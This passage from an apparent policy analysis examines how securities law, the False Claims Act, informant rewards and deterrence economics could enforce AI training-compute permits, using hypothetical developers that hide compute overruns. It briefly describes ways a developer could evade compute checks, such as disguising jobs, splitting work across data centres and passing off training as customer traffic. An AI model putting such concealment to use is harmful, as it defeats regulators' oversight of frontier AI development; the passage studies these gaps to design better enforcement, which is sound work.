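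Section 11 of the Securities Act applies when a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is false or misleading when it takes effect. Buyers can sue the company without proving intent, recklessness or even carelessness, and they usually don't have to show that they relied on the statement. They do have to show that their shares came from that offering.

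Directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and everyone who signed the statement can also be liable. Unlike the company, they can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the statement was true. For a claim about a training permit, a reasonable investigation would probably include having someone compare the declared total with the permit's definition.

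This gives companies and their banks a strong reason to check a document that the regulator does not vouch for. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". A permit authority that can't verify compute totals could give developers a similar reason to check their own figures.

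### Who pays, and how much

The SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) sets out the penalty caps, and its *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026) leaves them in place. The Securities Exchange Act, under which the SEC issued Rule 10b-5, has three general tiers of penalty, and the top tier covers fraud that causes or risks substantial losses. If the wrongdoer's gross gain is larger than the cap, a court can base the penalty on the gain instead.

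| Consequence | Who bears it | Amount or maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SEC civil penalty for fraud, per violation | Person or company | $236,451 for a person and $1,182,251 for a company, or the gross gain if larger |
| Disgorgement | Whoever profited | Net profit from the violation, plus interest |
| Damages under Rule 10b-5 | The company and people who made the statement | The losses that the fraud caused |
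| Damages under section 11 | The company, directors, signatories and underwriters | The fall in the shares' value, measured from no more than the offer price |
| Bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company | Individual | A set period or life |
| Conviction for a wilful violation of the Exchange Act | Person or company | 20 years in prison and $5 million for a person; $25 million for a company |

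Disgorgement means handing over the profits of wrongdoing. In Liu v. SEC (2020), the Supreme Court limited it to net profits and said the money should generally go to the victims. The profit from a hidden training run would be hard to measure, because the developer would argue that most of its revenue came from work its permit allowed.

The caps are small for a frontier developer, but the SEC can count several violations and has negotiated much larger settlements. The electric-truck company Nikola agreed to pay $125 million over claims about its technology, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. One Nikola video showed a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill.

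A bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company may worry an executive more than a fine that the company can pay. Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, accepted a ten-year bar and a $500,000 penalty in her settlement with the SEC. But a barred executive could still run a private AI laboratory.

### Signed certificates and the Scrushy trial

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign two certifications for each quarterly and annual report.

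Under section 302, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement or misleading omission. They also certify that the company has controls to bring important information to their attention and that they have evaluated how well those controls work. The SEC can sue over a false certificate.

Section 906 requires a second certificate stating that the report complies with the Exchange Act's reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet both requirements can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. Both penalties require knowledge, so a careless officer commits no crime under section 906.

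Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud that overstated earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had committed the fraud and lied to him about it. In June 2005, a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on every count.

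The certificate proved that Scrushy had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to convince jurors that he knew they were false, and they relied mainly on witnesses who hoped for lighter sentences. His acquittal alone can't show that certification fails, particularly since Weston Smith, one of the five finance chiefs, had pleaded guilty to false certification among other crimes.

Neither certificate covers a training declaration filed with another authority, but Section 302 would cover a statement about permit compliance in the annual report. Section 302's rules on controls are worth copying in a permit law, because a chief executive who must vouch for the system that counts training compute has to ask how it works. The law could also add a civil penalty for officers who certify a total without a reasonable check, so that enforcement doesn't depend only on proving they knew the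 total was false.

### Cases over false claims about AI

Recent AI cases mostly concern companies that exaggerated their technology, a practice known as "AI washing". The first came in March 2024, when the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid the SEC $225,000 and $175,000 over claims that they used AI in ways they did not. They neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Paul Roberts, the former chief executive of the advertising company Kubient, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison after pleading guilty in a criminal case parallel to the SEC's. Kubient sold software that was supposed to detect fake views of online adverts. According to the SEC, the company's share offering materials claimed that the software had prevented roughly 300% more fraud than rival products, though the company had analysed no actual data.

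Prosecutors say Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, raised more than $40 million by claiming that the app's AI completed purchases without human help. They allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero", that contractors in the Philippines and Romania placed the orders, and that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the rate. He has pleaded not guilty. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects the case to be the first real courtroom test of such claims about AI.

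The usage logs of a training run resemble the alleged dashboard in Nate's case. An internal count that contradicts a public claim is good evidence of scienter if someone responsible for the claim saw it. But a developer that exceeded its permit would be understating its training rather than overstating it. Investors who believed the developer might underestimate the legal risk but get a more capable model than they expected, and that would be a less familiar kind of fraud case.

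### Anthropic's statements to investors

Anthropic's share offering shows that statements about how companies develop AI now reach investors as well as safety experts. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, the day its registration statement took effect (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI, set the previous record of $75 billion in June.

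Anthropic's registration statement, known as an S-1, discusses a threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects that AI's contribution to research will help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the passage in three successive versions:

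| Filed | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to identify one until afterwards, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The first change described the failure as something that had already happened instead of something that might, which avoids the problem in the Alphabet case. Companies routinely amend these documents before selling shares, and section 11 applies to the version that takes effect, so the changes are not a sign of wrongdoing.

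The determination of 10 November rests partly on a forecast. Companies that are already public get special protection when they accompany forecasts with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. The rules on opinions in Omnicare, a section 11 case, still apply. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or quantify the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. These omissions make the forecast hard for outsiders to assess, but they don't make it misleading.

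A day earlier, in a safety document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. Still, a developer that writes for regulators, safety researchers and investors has to keep its accounts consistent, since a lawyer for any of these groups can read what it told the others.

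Anthropic disclosed information about the compute behind its 2026 models roughly two weeks after its shares began trading. If a listed company knowingly gave a false compute figure, investors could argue that it had misled them about its costs or technical lead, even if no permit was involved.

### Applying the rules to versions A and B

Suppose the developer with the 1.0 × 10^26 permit is a public company. It used 1.6 × 10^26 operations but declared only 0.9 × 10^26, and it tells investors that it complied with its permit.

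| | Version A: deliberate undercount | Version B: good-faith mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' suit under Rule 10b-5 | Strong if senior officers knew and the price later fell | Fails without scienter |
| Investors' suit under section 11, if the claim was in a registration statement | Company liable if the shares lost value because of it | Same |
| SEC lawsuit | Likely to succeed if senior officers knew | Possible for negligence in selling securities |
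| Criminal charges for securities fraud | Possible for those who knew | Unlikely |

The investors' case in version A is weakest on who knew about the overrun. Courts generally look for scienter in the people who made or approved the statement to investors, and many refuse to combine one employee's knowledge with another's statement. If engineers hid the overrun from the chief executive and finance chief, investors could lose under Rule 10b-5 even though the declaration was a deliberate lie. The engineers could still face charges under section 1001 for lying to the government.

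In version B, the outcome depends largely on where the developer made the mistake. If it wrote "we complied with our permit" in a registration statement, it would owe section 11 damages for any resulting loss, even if the mistake was honest. In an offering of $81.3 billion, a fall to 10% below the offer price would give buyers who still held their shares a potential claim of about $8.1 billion. If the same sentence appeared only in a later annual report, buyers would have no claim under Rule 10b-5. The developer could reduce its risk by writing "we believe we complied", if it had a real basis for the belief and disclosed any serious doubts.

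### What a law for investors leaves out

Securities law compensates people who traded at the wrong price. Members of the public endangered by a prohibited training run would have no claim under that law, and neither would investors if the danger never affected the share price.

An undetected lie can benefit shareholders, because the developer gets a better model, its revenue grows, and its shares rise. Investors lose money only when someone exposes the overrun, so until then securities law does little to make discovery more likely, apart from the rewards the SEC pays informants.

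How far the share price falls when a false declaration comes to light depends largely on what the permit authority can do. If it can impose only a $1 million penalty, the price may barely move, leaving investors little loss to recover. If it can revoke the permit or force the developer to delete the model, the price could fall sharply and damages would follow. Securities law can therefore increase the effect of a strong penalty for misdeclaration but can't substitute for one.

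Private companies face less risk under securities law. Rule 10b-5 covers them, as the charges over Nate illustrate, but they normally file no registration statement or certified reports. Their investors also have no efficient market price to rely on, so each must usually prove that they personally relied on the false statement. A nonprofit laboratory that used donations to train a model and sold no securities would fall outside these rules, even if it held a permit for the same run.

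## Fraud on the public purse: the False Claims Act and rewards for informants

Under the US False Claims Act, a company that lies to obtain federal money, or to avoid paying what it owes the government, is liable for three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Private informants can bring the case and keep part of the proceeds. The Act would cover a false training declaration only if federal money depended on it, so a lie that secured nothing but a permit would probably fall outside the Act. A permit authority might still want to offer informants similar rewards, because people who work for the developer are the most likely to know that a compute total is false.

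### False claims, false certificates and unpaid debts

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after contractors billed the government for worthless or nonexistent goods during the Civil War. The current text, *False claims* in the U.S. Code, makes a person liable for knowingly presenting a false claim for payment or knowingly using a false record that is material to such a claim. The claim can go to a contractor or grant recipient spending federal money on the government's behalf, so a developer can break the law without billing a federal agency.

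The penalty for each violation is between $14,308 and $28,619, according to the eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment*. Such sums are small for a frontier developer, and in a large case the damages of three times the government's loss matter far more. A court can reduce the multiplier to two if the defendant tells investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation and cooperates fully. The defendant must also come forward before any case begins and without knowing of an investigation.

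Many cases involve false certification. In the simplest kind, a supplier falsely states that it has met a condition. In the other, implied false certification, the supplier describes what it delivered but omits a breach that makes the description misleading.

A "reverse" false claim is a lie that avoids a payment to the government. Importers make such claims when they misdescribe goods to reduce customs duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) describes a case in which the court let a claim proceed where false declarations had led a customs broker to file forms that understated the duties owed. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly conceals or improperly avoids a debt to the government, even if they make no false statement.

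### Escobar and the materiality of a broken rule

The leading decision on implied certification and materiality is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic that billed Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Her mother and stepfather alleged that only one of the five professionals who treated her held a proper licence. The clinic's bills used codes for services such as individual therapy and did not mention the missing licences.

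Thomas (2016), writing for a unanimous Court, held that such bills can be false claims if they make specific statements about the services and the undisclosed breach makes those statements half-truths. The Court left open whether a bare request for payment implies that the sender has obeyed every rule. A developer that bills an agency for "a model trained under permit" while hiding an overrun would therefore run a greater risk of liability than one that bills only an amount.

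The breach must also be material to the government's decision to pay. Whether a rule is labelled a condition of payment does not settle whether breaking it is material. In Thomas's example, a supplier of guns that do not shoot cannot defend itself by saying the contract never required them to. But the Court refused to treat a health clinic's use of foreign staplers as fraud just because its contract required American ones.

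The government's behaviour is important evidence of whether a rule was material. If an agency knows that a supplier has broken a rule but still pays in full, the rule probably was not material. That principle helped Trinity Industries, a maker of roadside guardrail equipment accused of hiding a design change from the Federal Highway Administration. Inside Government Contracts (2017) recounts that a court entered a $663 million judgment against Trinity, although the agency had kept its approval in place and further testing had supported the product. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 2017.

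An agency that wants to rely on compute certificates would therefore have to act on them. If it learned of several overruns and kept paying, the next developer could argue that the agency did not care about total compute. This risk is real when the agency depends on the developer's model and has no ready substitute.

### SuperValu and the honest mistake

The Act's definition of "knowingly" includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), the Supreme Court explained how these standards apply when a rule is ambiguous. Medicare and Medicaid often capped what they paid a pharmacy at its "usual and customary" price. SuperValu reported its full retail prices even though it offered discounts to many customers, and informants presented evidence that the company believed the discounted prices were the correct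 ones to report.

Lower courts had ruled for SuperValu because a reasonable company could have read the phrase differently. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because the test is what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim. A company that thinks its claim is false cannot rely on a more favourable reading that its lawyers find later.

In version B of the permit case, the developer sincerely believed that only the main run counted towards its total. If it used the declaration to obtain federal money, that belief would usually be a defence even if a careful reader of the permit would have known it was wrong, because the Act does not punish ordinary negligence.

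Managers who had ignored an engineer's warning about the method could lose that defence. The Supreme Court also left open whether defendants can be reckless for missing a risk so obvious that they should have known about it. Version B could raise that question, because the permit expressly lists data generation and abandoned restarts.

In version A, by contrast, the staff knew the right method and left out two items anyway. Expert testimony that other developers count only the main run would not help them.

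### When federal money depends on compute

Frontier developers already sell to the federal government. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A false compute total would make the bills under such contracts false only if it affected a payment.

| Link to federal money | Would the Act cover a knowingly false total? |
|---|---|
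| A contract that requires training within a permit | Yes, if the breach is material to payment |
| A research grant with a compute limit | Yes, on the same condition |
| Subsidised computing | Probably, if the government pays a cloud company for it |
| A federal fee that rises with declared compute | Yes, as a reverse false claim |
| A permit with no fee, or a flat one | Probably not |

The Act less clearly covers subsidised computing when the developer uses a government supercomputer, because it applies to requests for "money or property" and a developer could argue that time on a machine is a service. Credits that an agency buys from a cloud company avoid this problem because they cost the government money.

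The Act would apply most directly if developers owed a fee based on compute. Suppose a federal authority charged $1 million for every 10^25 operations. The developer in version A, which declared 0.9 × 10^26, would pay $9 million instead of the $16 million due on its true total of 1.6 × 10^26. The government would lose $7 million, so the developer would owe $21 million plus a penalty. The developer in version C, which files nothing, would avoid the whole $16 million. If it knew that it owed the fee, it could be liable for $48 million without having made a false statement, so filing nothing would lose the advantage it has under most of the chemical weapons laws.

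A bare permit is different because the developer is asking for permission, not money. In Cleveland v. United States (2000), the Supreme Court held that an unissued state gambling licence was not "property" in the state's hands under the mail fraud statute. A court would probably reason the same way about a training permit.

An informant might argue instead that hiding the overrun let the developer avoid a fine. The Act defines an obligation to pay as an established duty, which can arise from a relationship between a licensor and a licensee. But in Simoneaux v. DuPont (2016), a federal appeals court held that a penalty the government had not yet imposed was not an established duty. The chemical company in that case was accused of failing to report gas leaks to a regulator, which is similar to a developer failing to report compute.

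### A $50 million contract with a false certificate

Suppose an agency agrees to pay $50 million for an AI model, billed in ten invoices of $5 million, on condition that the developer trained it within the permit. The developer certifies a total of 0.9 × 10^26 operations, knowing that the true figure is 1.6 × 10^26. The model works as promised, and the undeclared computation may have improved it.

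| How the court measures the loss | Loss | Tripled |
|---|---|---|
| The agency received a model worth the full price | $0 | $0 |
| The breach made the model worth $10 million less | $10 million | $30 million |
| The agency lost the whole price, since it would not have signed | $50 million | $150 million |

Penalties on ten false invoices would add between $143,080 and $286,190.

The outcome in the first row is a serious possibility. When SuperValu's case returned to the trial court, the company argued that evidence of overpayment showed only its own gain, not a loss to the government, according to the National Law Review. In 2025, after 14 years of litigation, the jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that the informants had not proved any loss. The court entered judgment for the company, which owed no damages. The informants then asked for a penalty on each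 claim, but Dorsey & Whitney's *SuperValu* (2025) reports that the judge refused, noting that the regional appeals court had not decided whether penalties are available without a loss.

The second measure is common when the government receives something useful. In United States v. Science Applications International Corporation (2010), which concerned undisclosed conflicts of interest, a federal appeals court said that a jury could not ignore the value of the work the government had received.

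Even then, the result depends on whether the court subtracts the model's value before or after tripling the price. If the price is $50 million and the model is worth $40 million, subtracting first gives $30 million, while tripling first gives $110 million. Courts have disagreed on which method to use, but the Seventh Circuit appeals court chose to subtract first in United States v. Anchor Mortgage (2013).

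The third measure suits programmes that exist to fund a particular kind of recipient. In Longhi v. Lithium Power Technologies (2009), a company lied to win research grants for small businesses, and an appeals court upheld damages based on the full value of the grants. An agency that bought an AI model would have a weaker argument, because it received a working product. Its argument would be stronger if the permit authority ordered the developer to delete the model, because the agency could no longer use it.

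A developer that reported its own lie in time could have the damages multiplier reduced from three to two, which would save it up to $50 million on the largest measure of damages.

### Informants who sue for the government

A qui tam action is a suit that a private person brings on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Mann notes in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud* that contractors call these informants bounty hunters. The informant files the complaint secretly and gives the government the evidence. The government then has at least 60 days, and often much longer, to decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the informant can continue alone.

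The U.S. Code's *Civil actions for false claims* sets the informant's share at 15% to 25% if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. On a recovery of $150 million, an engineer who exposed the false certificate would receive $22.5 million to $45 million. A court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and a person convicted of taking part gets nothing. These rules may deter some of the best witnesses in version A, because the staff who know how the total was falsified may have helped falsify it.

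These suits produce most of the money recovered under the Act. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes more than $5.3 billion of that year's total to them. Informants filed a record 1,297 new suits that year. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) points out that the total overstates what the government has received, because it includes judgments still on appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. More than $5.7 billion of the total concerned health care, where the government pays many bills and informants can compare them with patients' records.

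Cybersecurity cases resemble training declarations more closely because they concern how a supplier worked as well as what it delivered. In July 2025 the biotechnology company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies gene-sequencing systems with inadequate cybersecurity. The informant, a former employee, received $1.9 million.

Qui tam actions are too slow to stop a training run that lasts a few months. The suit against SuperValu, for example, stayed secret from 2011 to 2015. An informant's best chance of stopping an overrun would be to alert the permit authority at once. The prospect of a later suit could still deter the developer, because every engineer who saw the logs would have a financial reason to report the overrun.

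The government also keeps the power to end a suit. Brook Jackson, who had worked for a company running some of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government first declined to join the suit, then intervened and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing among other things that it lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026 (*United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, Willett 2026). A government that relied on a developer for military or intelligence work could likewise decide that a suit over the developer's compute totals was not worth the trouble and ask a court to dismiss it.

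### The constitutional challenge

Qui tam actions face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, an informant's suit begun in 2019. Mizelle held that a person who sues for the government exercises executive power and must therefore be appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers. She drew on doubts expressed by three Supreme Court justices, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

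On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court overturned that decision. It held that informants are not federal officers, because they do not hold a "continuing" position (Seyfarth, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026). Four other federal appeals courts had already rejected similar challenges.

The dispute isn't over. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that the court sent two questions back to Mizelle: whether these suits conflict with the clause that gives the President executive power, and whether they conflict with the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Other challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Informants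 can still sue for now, but a permit law that depended on their suits would carry some risk, because the Supreme Court might one day stop them. Paying informants for tips while leaving the lawsuits to the authority would avoid most of that risk.

### Rewards without a private lawsuit

The SEC already rewards informants under a programme that Congress created in 2010. An informant who voluntarily provides original information can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. Informants can stay anonymous by acting through a lawyer. In May 2023 the SEC announced its largest award, of almost $279 million.

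The informant cannot take the case to court if the SEC does nothing, and the tip must concern a securities violation. An engineer who knew about a hidden overrun could therefore qualify for a reward only if the developer had also misled investors about it.

| Scheme | Reward | Who can sue over the violation |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | 15% to 30% in most successful suits | The informant or the Justice Department |
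| SEC award programme | 10% to 30% if sanctions exceed $1 million | The SEC |
| California's SB 53 | None | The state Attorney General |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | None | The bill covers only retaliation |

SB 53 protects informants but does not reward them. It bars developers from punishing the staff it covers for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give those staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on the company's response. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

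Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law in AI development, as well as serious dangers to public safety or national security. Remedies for retaliation would include reinstatement and double back pay. The protection is broader than SB 53's, which is limited to staff who work on safety risks, so the engineer who adds up chip-hours would probably qualify.

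Neither measure would do much to compensate an employee who formally kept their job but whose career in a small industry ended anyway. Frontier developers often pay partly in shares, so an employee who exposes an overrun may also reduce the value of their own savings. Rewards can offset these losses, although they may attract weak tips that an authority has to pay people to examine. Protection costs the authority less and also covers employees who raise a concern without wanting money.

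### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Legal protection also depends on whom an employee talks to. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

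The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

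The public accounts do not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff send to an evaluator, such as protecting trade secrets or information about security weaknesses. But if managers can decide afterwards that an employee told the evaluator too much, other employees may withhold information the evaluator needs.

SB 53 would not clearly resolve such a dispute. It protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not list private evaluators such as METR. The False Claims Act protects employees who take lawful steps towards a suit or try to stop a violation, but it would not help if no federal money was involved. A permit law that used outside auditors could protect reports to them and specify what staff may show them, including the usage logs behind a declared total. Employees would then know before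 speaking to an auditor whether the law protected them.

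## How large a penalty must be, given the chance of being caught

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from a false declaration and has a one-in-five chance of being penalized for it. The penalty must then be at least $500 million, or the developer can expect to profit from lying. In this example, California's $1 million maximum is far too small, while the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is just large enough. The chance of detection is the least certain of these inputs, because nobody has measured it for training compute.

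### The basic condition

The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if it promises them more than they could get by using their time and money in some other way. The expected utility of an offence is then

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U a function that converts money into utility, or satisfaction. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average result, so a certain loss of $100 million is as bad as a 20% chance of losing $500 million. For such a person the formula reduces to Y − p × f.

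Now let G be what a developer gains by lying instead of telling the truth, and F the penalty for the lie. A risk-neutral developer lies when G is greater than p × F, the expected penalty. To deter it, lawmakers need

F ≥ G / p

If the gain (G) is $100 million and the chance of being caught (p) is 20%, the required penalty (F) is $500 million. Both inputs are invented, but the gain is modest for a large developer. One with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million in less than two days.

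| Chance of having to pay | Penalty needed to deter a $100 million gain | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Expected cost of a $600 million fine (3% of $20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $1 million | $600 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $500,000 | $300 million |
| 20% | $500 million | $200,000 | $120 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 5% | $2 billion | $50,000 | $30 million |
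| 1% | $10 billion | $10,000 | $6 million |

The $1 million fine would not deter lying even if the authority caught every lie. The $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of detection were at least one in six. But if the authority usually imposed only a quarter of the maximum, it would need to catch two lies in three. A cap based on turnover also depends on the company's size rather than on what it gains by lying. If the hidden computation were worth $1 billion to the same developer, a $600 million fine would be too small even if detection were certain.

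Damage to the developer's reputation adds to F. If departing customers and business partners would cost it $150 million once the lie became public, a fine of $350 million would be enough. A fall in the share price is a poor measure of that damage because part of the fall reflects the fine investors expect, so adding the whole fall to the fine would count the fine twice. A confidential settlement would prevent most of the reputational loss.

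The formula also assumes that a developer keeps its gain even if it is caught. If the authority can take away the whole gain, the additional fine only has to be G × (1 − p) / p, or $400 million in the example.

### Where the assumptions break down

The number p is the chance that the authority notices the false total, proves it, and persuades a court to impose the full penalty. If it has a 50% chance of noticing, a 50% chance of proving what it noticed, and an 80% chance of then getting the full penalty, p is 20%. An authority with excellent inspectors and weak lawyers could easily have a lower p than one with weak inspectors and excellent lawyers.

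Delay makes a penalty cheaper. SuperValu's case took 14 years to reach a verdict. If a developer expects to pay a $500 million fine in five years and can earn 10% a year on the money until then, the fine is equivalent to paying about $310 million today. The fine would have to be about $805 million to have the same effect as an immediate $500 million fine.

Few people are exactly risk-neutral. In Becker's model, someone who dislikes risk is deterred more by a percentage increase in the fine than by the same percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and the reverse is true of someone who likes risk. People with judicial experience often think that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker pointed out that if they are right, offenders must like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. A start-up that will run out of money unless its next model beats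 its rivals' may also act as if it likes risk, because it has little to lose from a bad gamble. A fine of F = G / p would then be too low to deter it.

Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less safe. To account for this, the law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), multiplied the expected penalty by one minus the sum of the two error rates. Suppose an authority audits 40% of declarations, and its audits miss half of the false ones. A false declaration then has a 20% chance of being caught, and the penalty must be $500 million. If the audits also accuse 5% of the honest developers they examine, lying raises the chance of a penalty by only 18 percentage points, so the penalty must rise to about $556 million.

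Raising F is also likely to lower p. A developer facing a $2 billion penalty has more reason to spend money on disguising jobs, splitting work between data centres and limiting who sees the logs. This concealment offsets part of the deterrent effect of a larger fine.

### How easily an authority could check a compute total

Ansari found no independent check on compute figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom, and also rated the tools that could provide one.

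| Tool | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours and types of chip | Omits a developer's own data centres and doesn't add up work across providers | Usable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job is AI training, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise | Usable now where developers cooperate |
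| Power monitoring | That a large cluster was busy | Cannot by itself distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation | Usable now for rough estimates |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | The number of operations | No working prototype; 18 months to four years to develop, then four more to spread widely | Needs research |

In the permit case, the data generation and abandoned restart that the developer left out would take about 40 million hours on H100 chips at half speed. That much use would be hard to miss in a single cloud provider's bills, but there might be no bill if the developer used its own chips. Software trained to recognise AI training might miss the data generation, since that involves running a finished model. A power meter would show that the chips were busy, but the developer could say they were answering customers' questions.

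Outside estimates of a developer's computing power would not establish whether its declaration is accurate either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the computing power a developer uses from the amount it owns, because some developers rent most of their capacity and others get a share of a parent company's. Even a good estimate of the total wouldn't show how much went into one training run. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says outsiders have also generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. An authority that treated such estimates as proof could accuse honest developers of hiding compute, so the estimates are better used as a reason to inspect.

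Combining several weak checks can reduce the penalty needed. Suppose billing records have a 10% chance of exposing a false total, an informant has a 10% chance, and power data has a 5% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 23%. The necessary penalty would then be about $434 million, compared with $1 billion if billing records were the only check. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, since a developer that fooled one might know how to fool another.

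Until someone has tested these tools against a developer that is trying to cheat, it would be safer to set penalties on the assumption that p, the chance of being caught, is low. If p is 5%, the penalty for a lie that gains the developer $100 million is $2 billion. A government that finds this figure absurd has a good reason to pay for inspections, because raising p to 20% would cut the penalty to $500 million.

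### Fines that nobody can pay

A government short of inspectors could instead check very little and threaten a fine of $10 billion. Becker's model supports this for risk-neutral offenders. Inspectors and courts use resources, while a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest way to reach a given expected penalty is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Becker thought the same saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but convicted few offenders. He also recognised that judges and juries might be unwilling to convict when punishments are harsh.

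The more basic obstacle is that the developer may not have $10 billion. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. The expected penalty is therefore p multiplied by F or by the developer's assets, whichever is smaller. For a start-up with $200 million, a $500 million fine at a 20% chance has an expected cost of $40 million, not $100 million. To deter a $100 million lie, the authority would need a 50% chance of making the start-up pay. A large developer could limit its losses in the same way by holding the permit through a subsidiary with little money, unless the law also makes the parent company liable.

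Shavell's main example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The gap between a company's assets and the harm it can cause could be far wider for AI. If a prohibited training run led to $1 trillion of damage, and the authority had a 20% chance of tracing it to the developer, the penalty would have to be $5 trillion for the expected penalty to equal the harm.

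A penalty for misdeclaration avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have to match the harm. It only has to exceed the developer's gain from lying (G) divided by the chance of being caught (p), and the authority can impose it before any harm occurs. A large developer can pay $500 million, but if its managers believe that one hidden run would put them permanently ahead of their rivals, G may be so large that no fine the developer could pay would deter them.

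Limited assets also affect the choice between penalising every wrong total and penalising only careless ones. Shavell found that a negligence rule works better on parties with little money, because they escape liability by taking proper care. Suppose a laboratory has $60 million, the penalty for a wrong total is $200 million, and a good accounting system would cost $4 million and cut the chance of a penalty from 10% to 5%. If every wrong total is penalised, the system saves the laboratory only $3 million on average, because it can lose no more than the $60 million it has. If only careless errors are penalised, the system removes the whole expected loss of $6 million, which is more than it costs.

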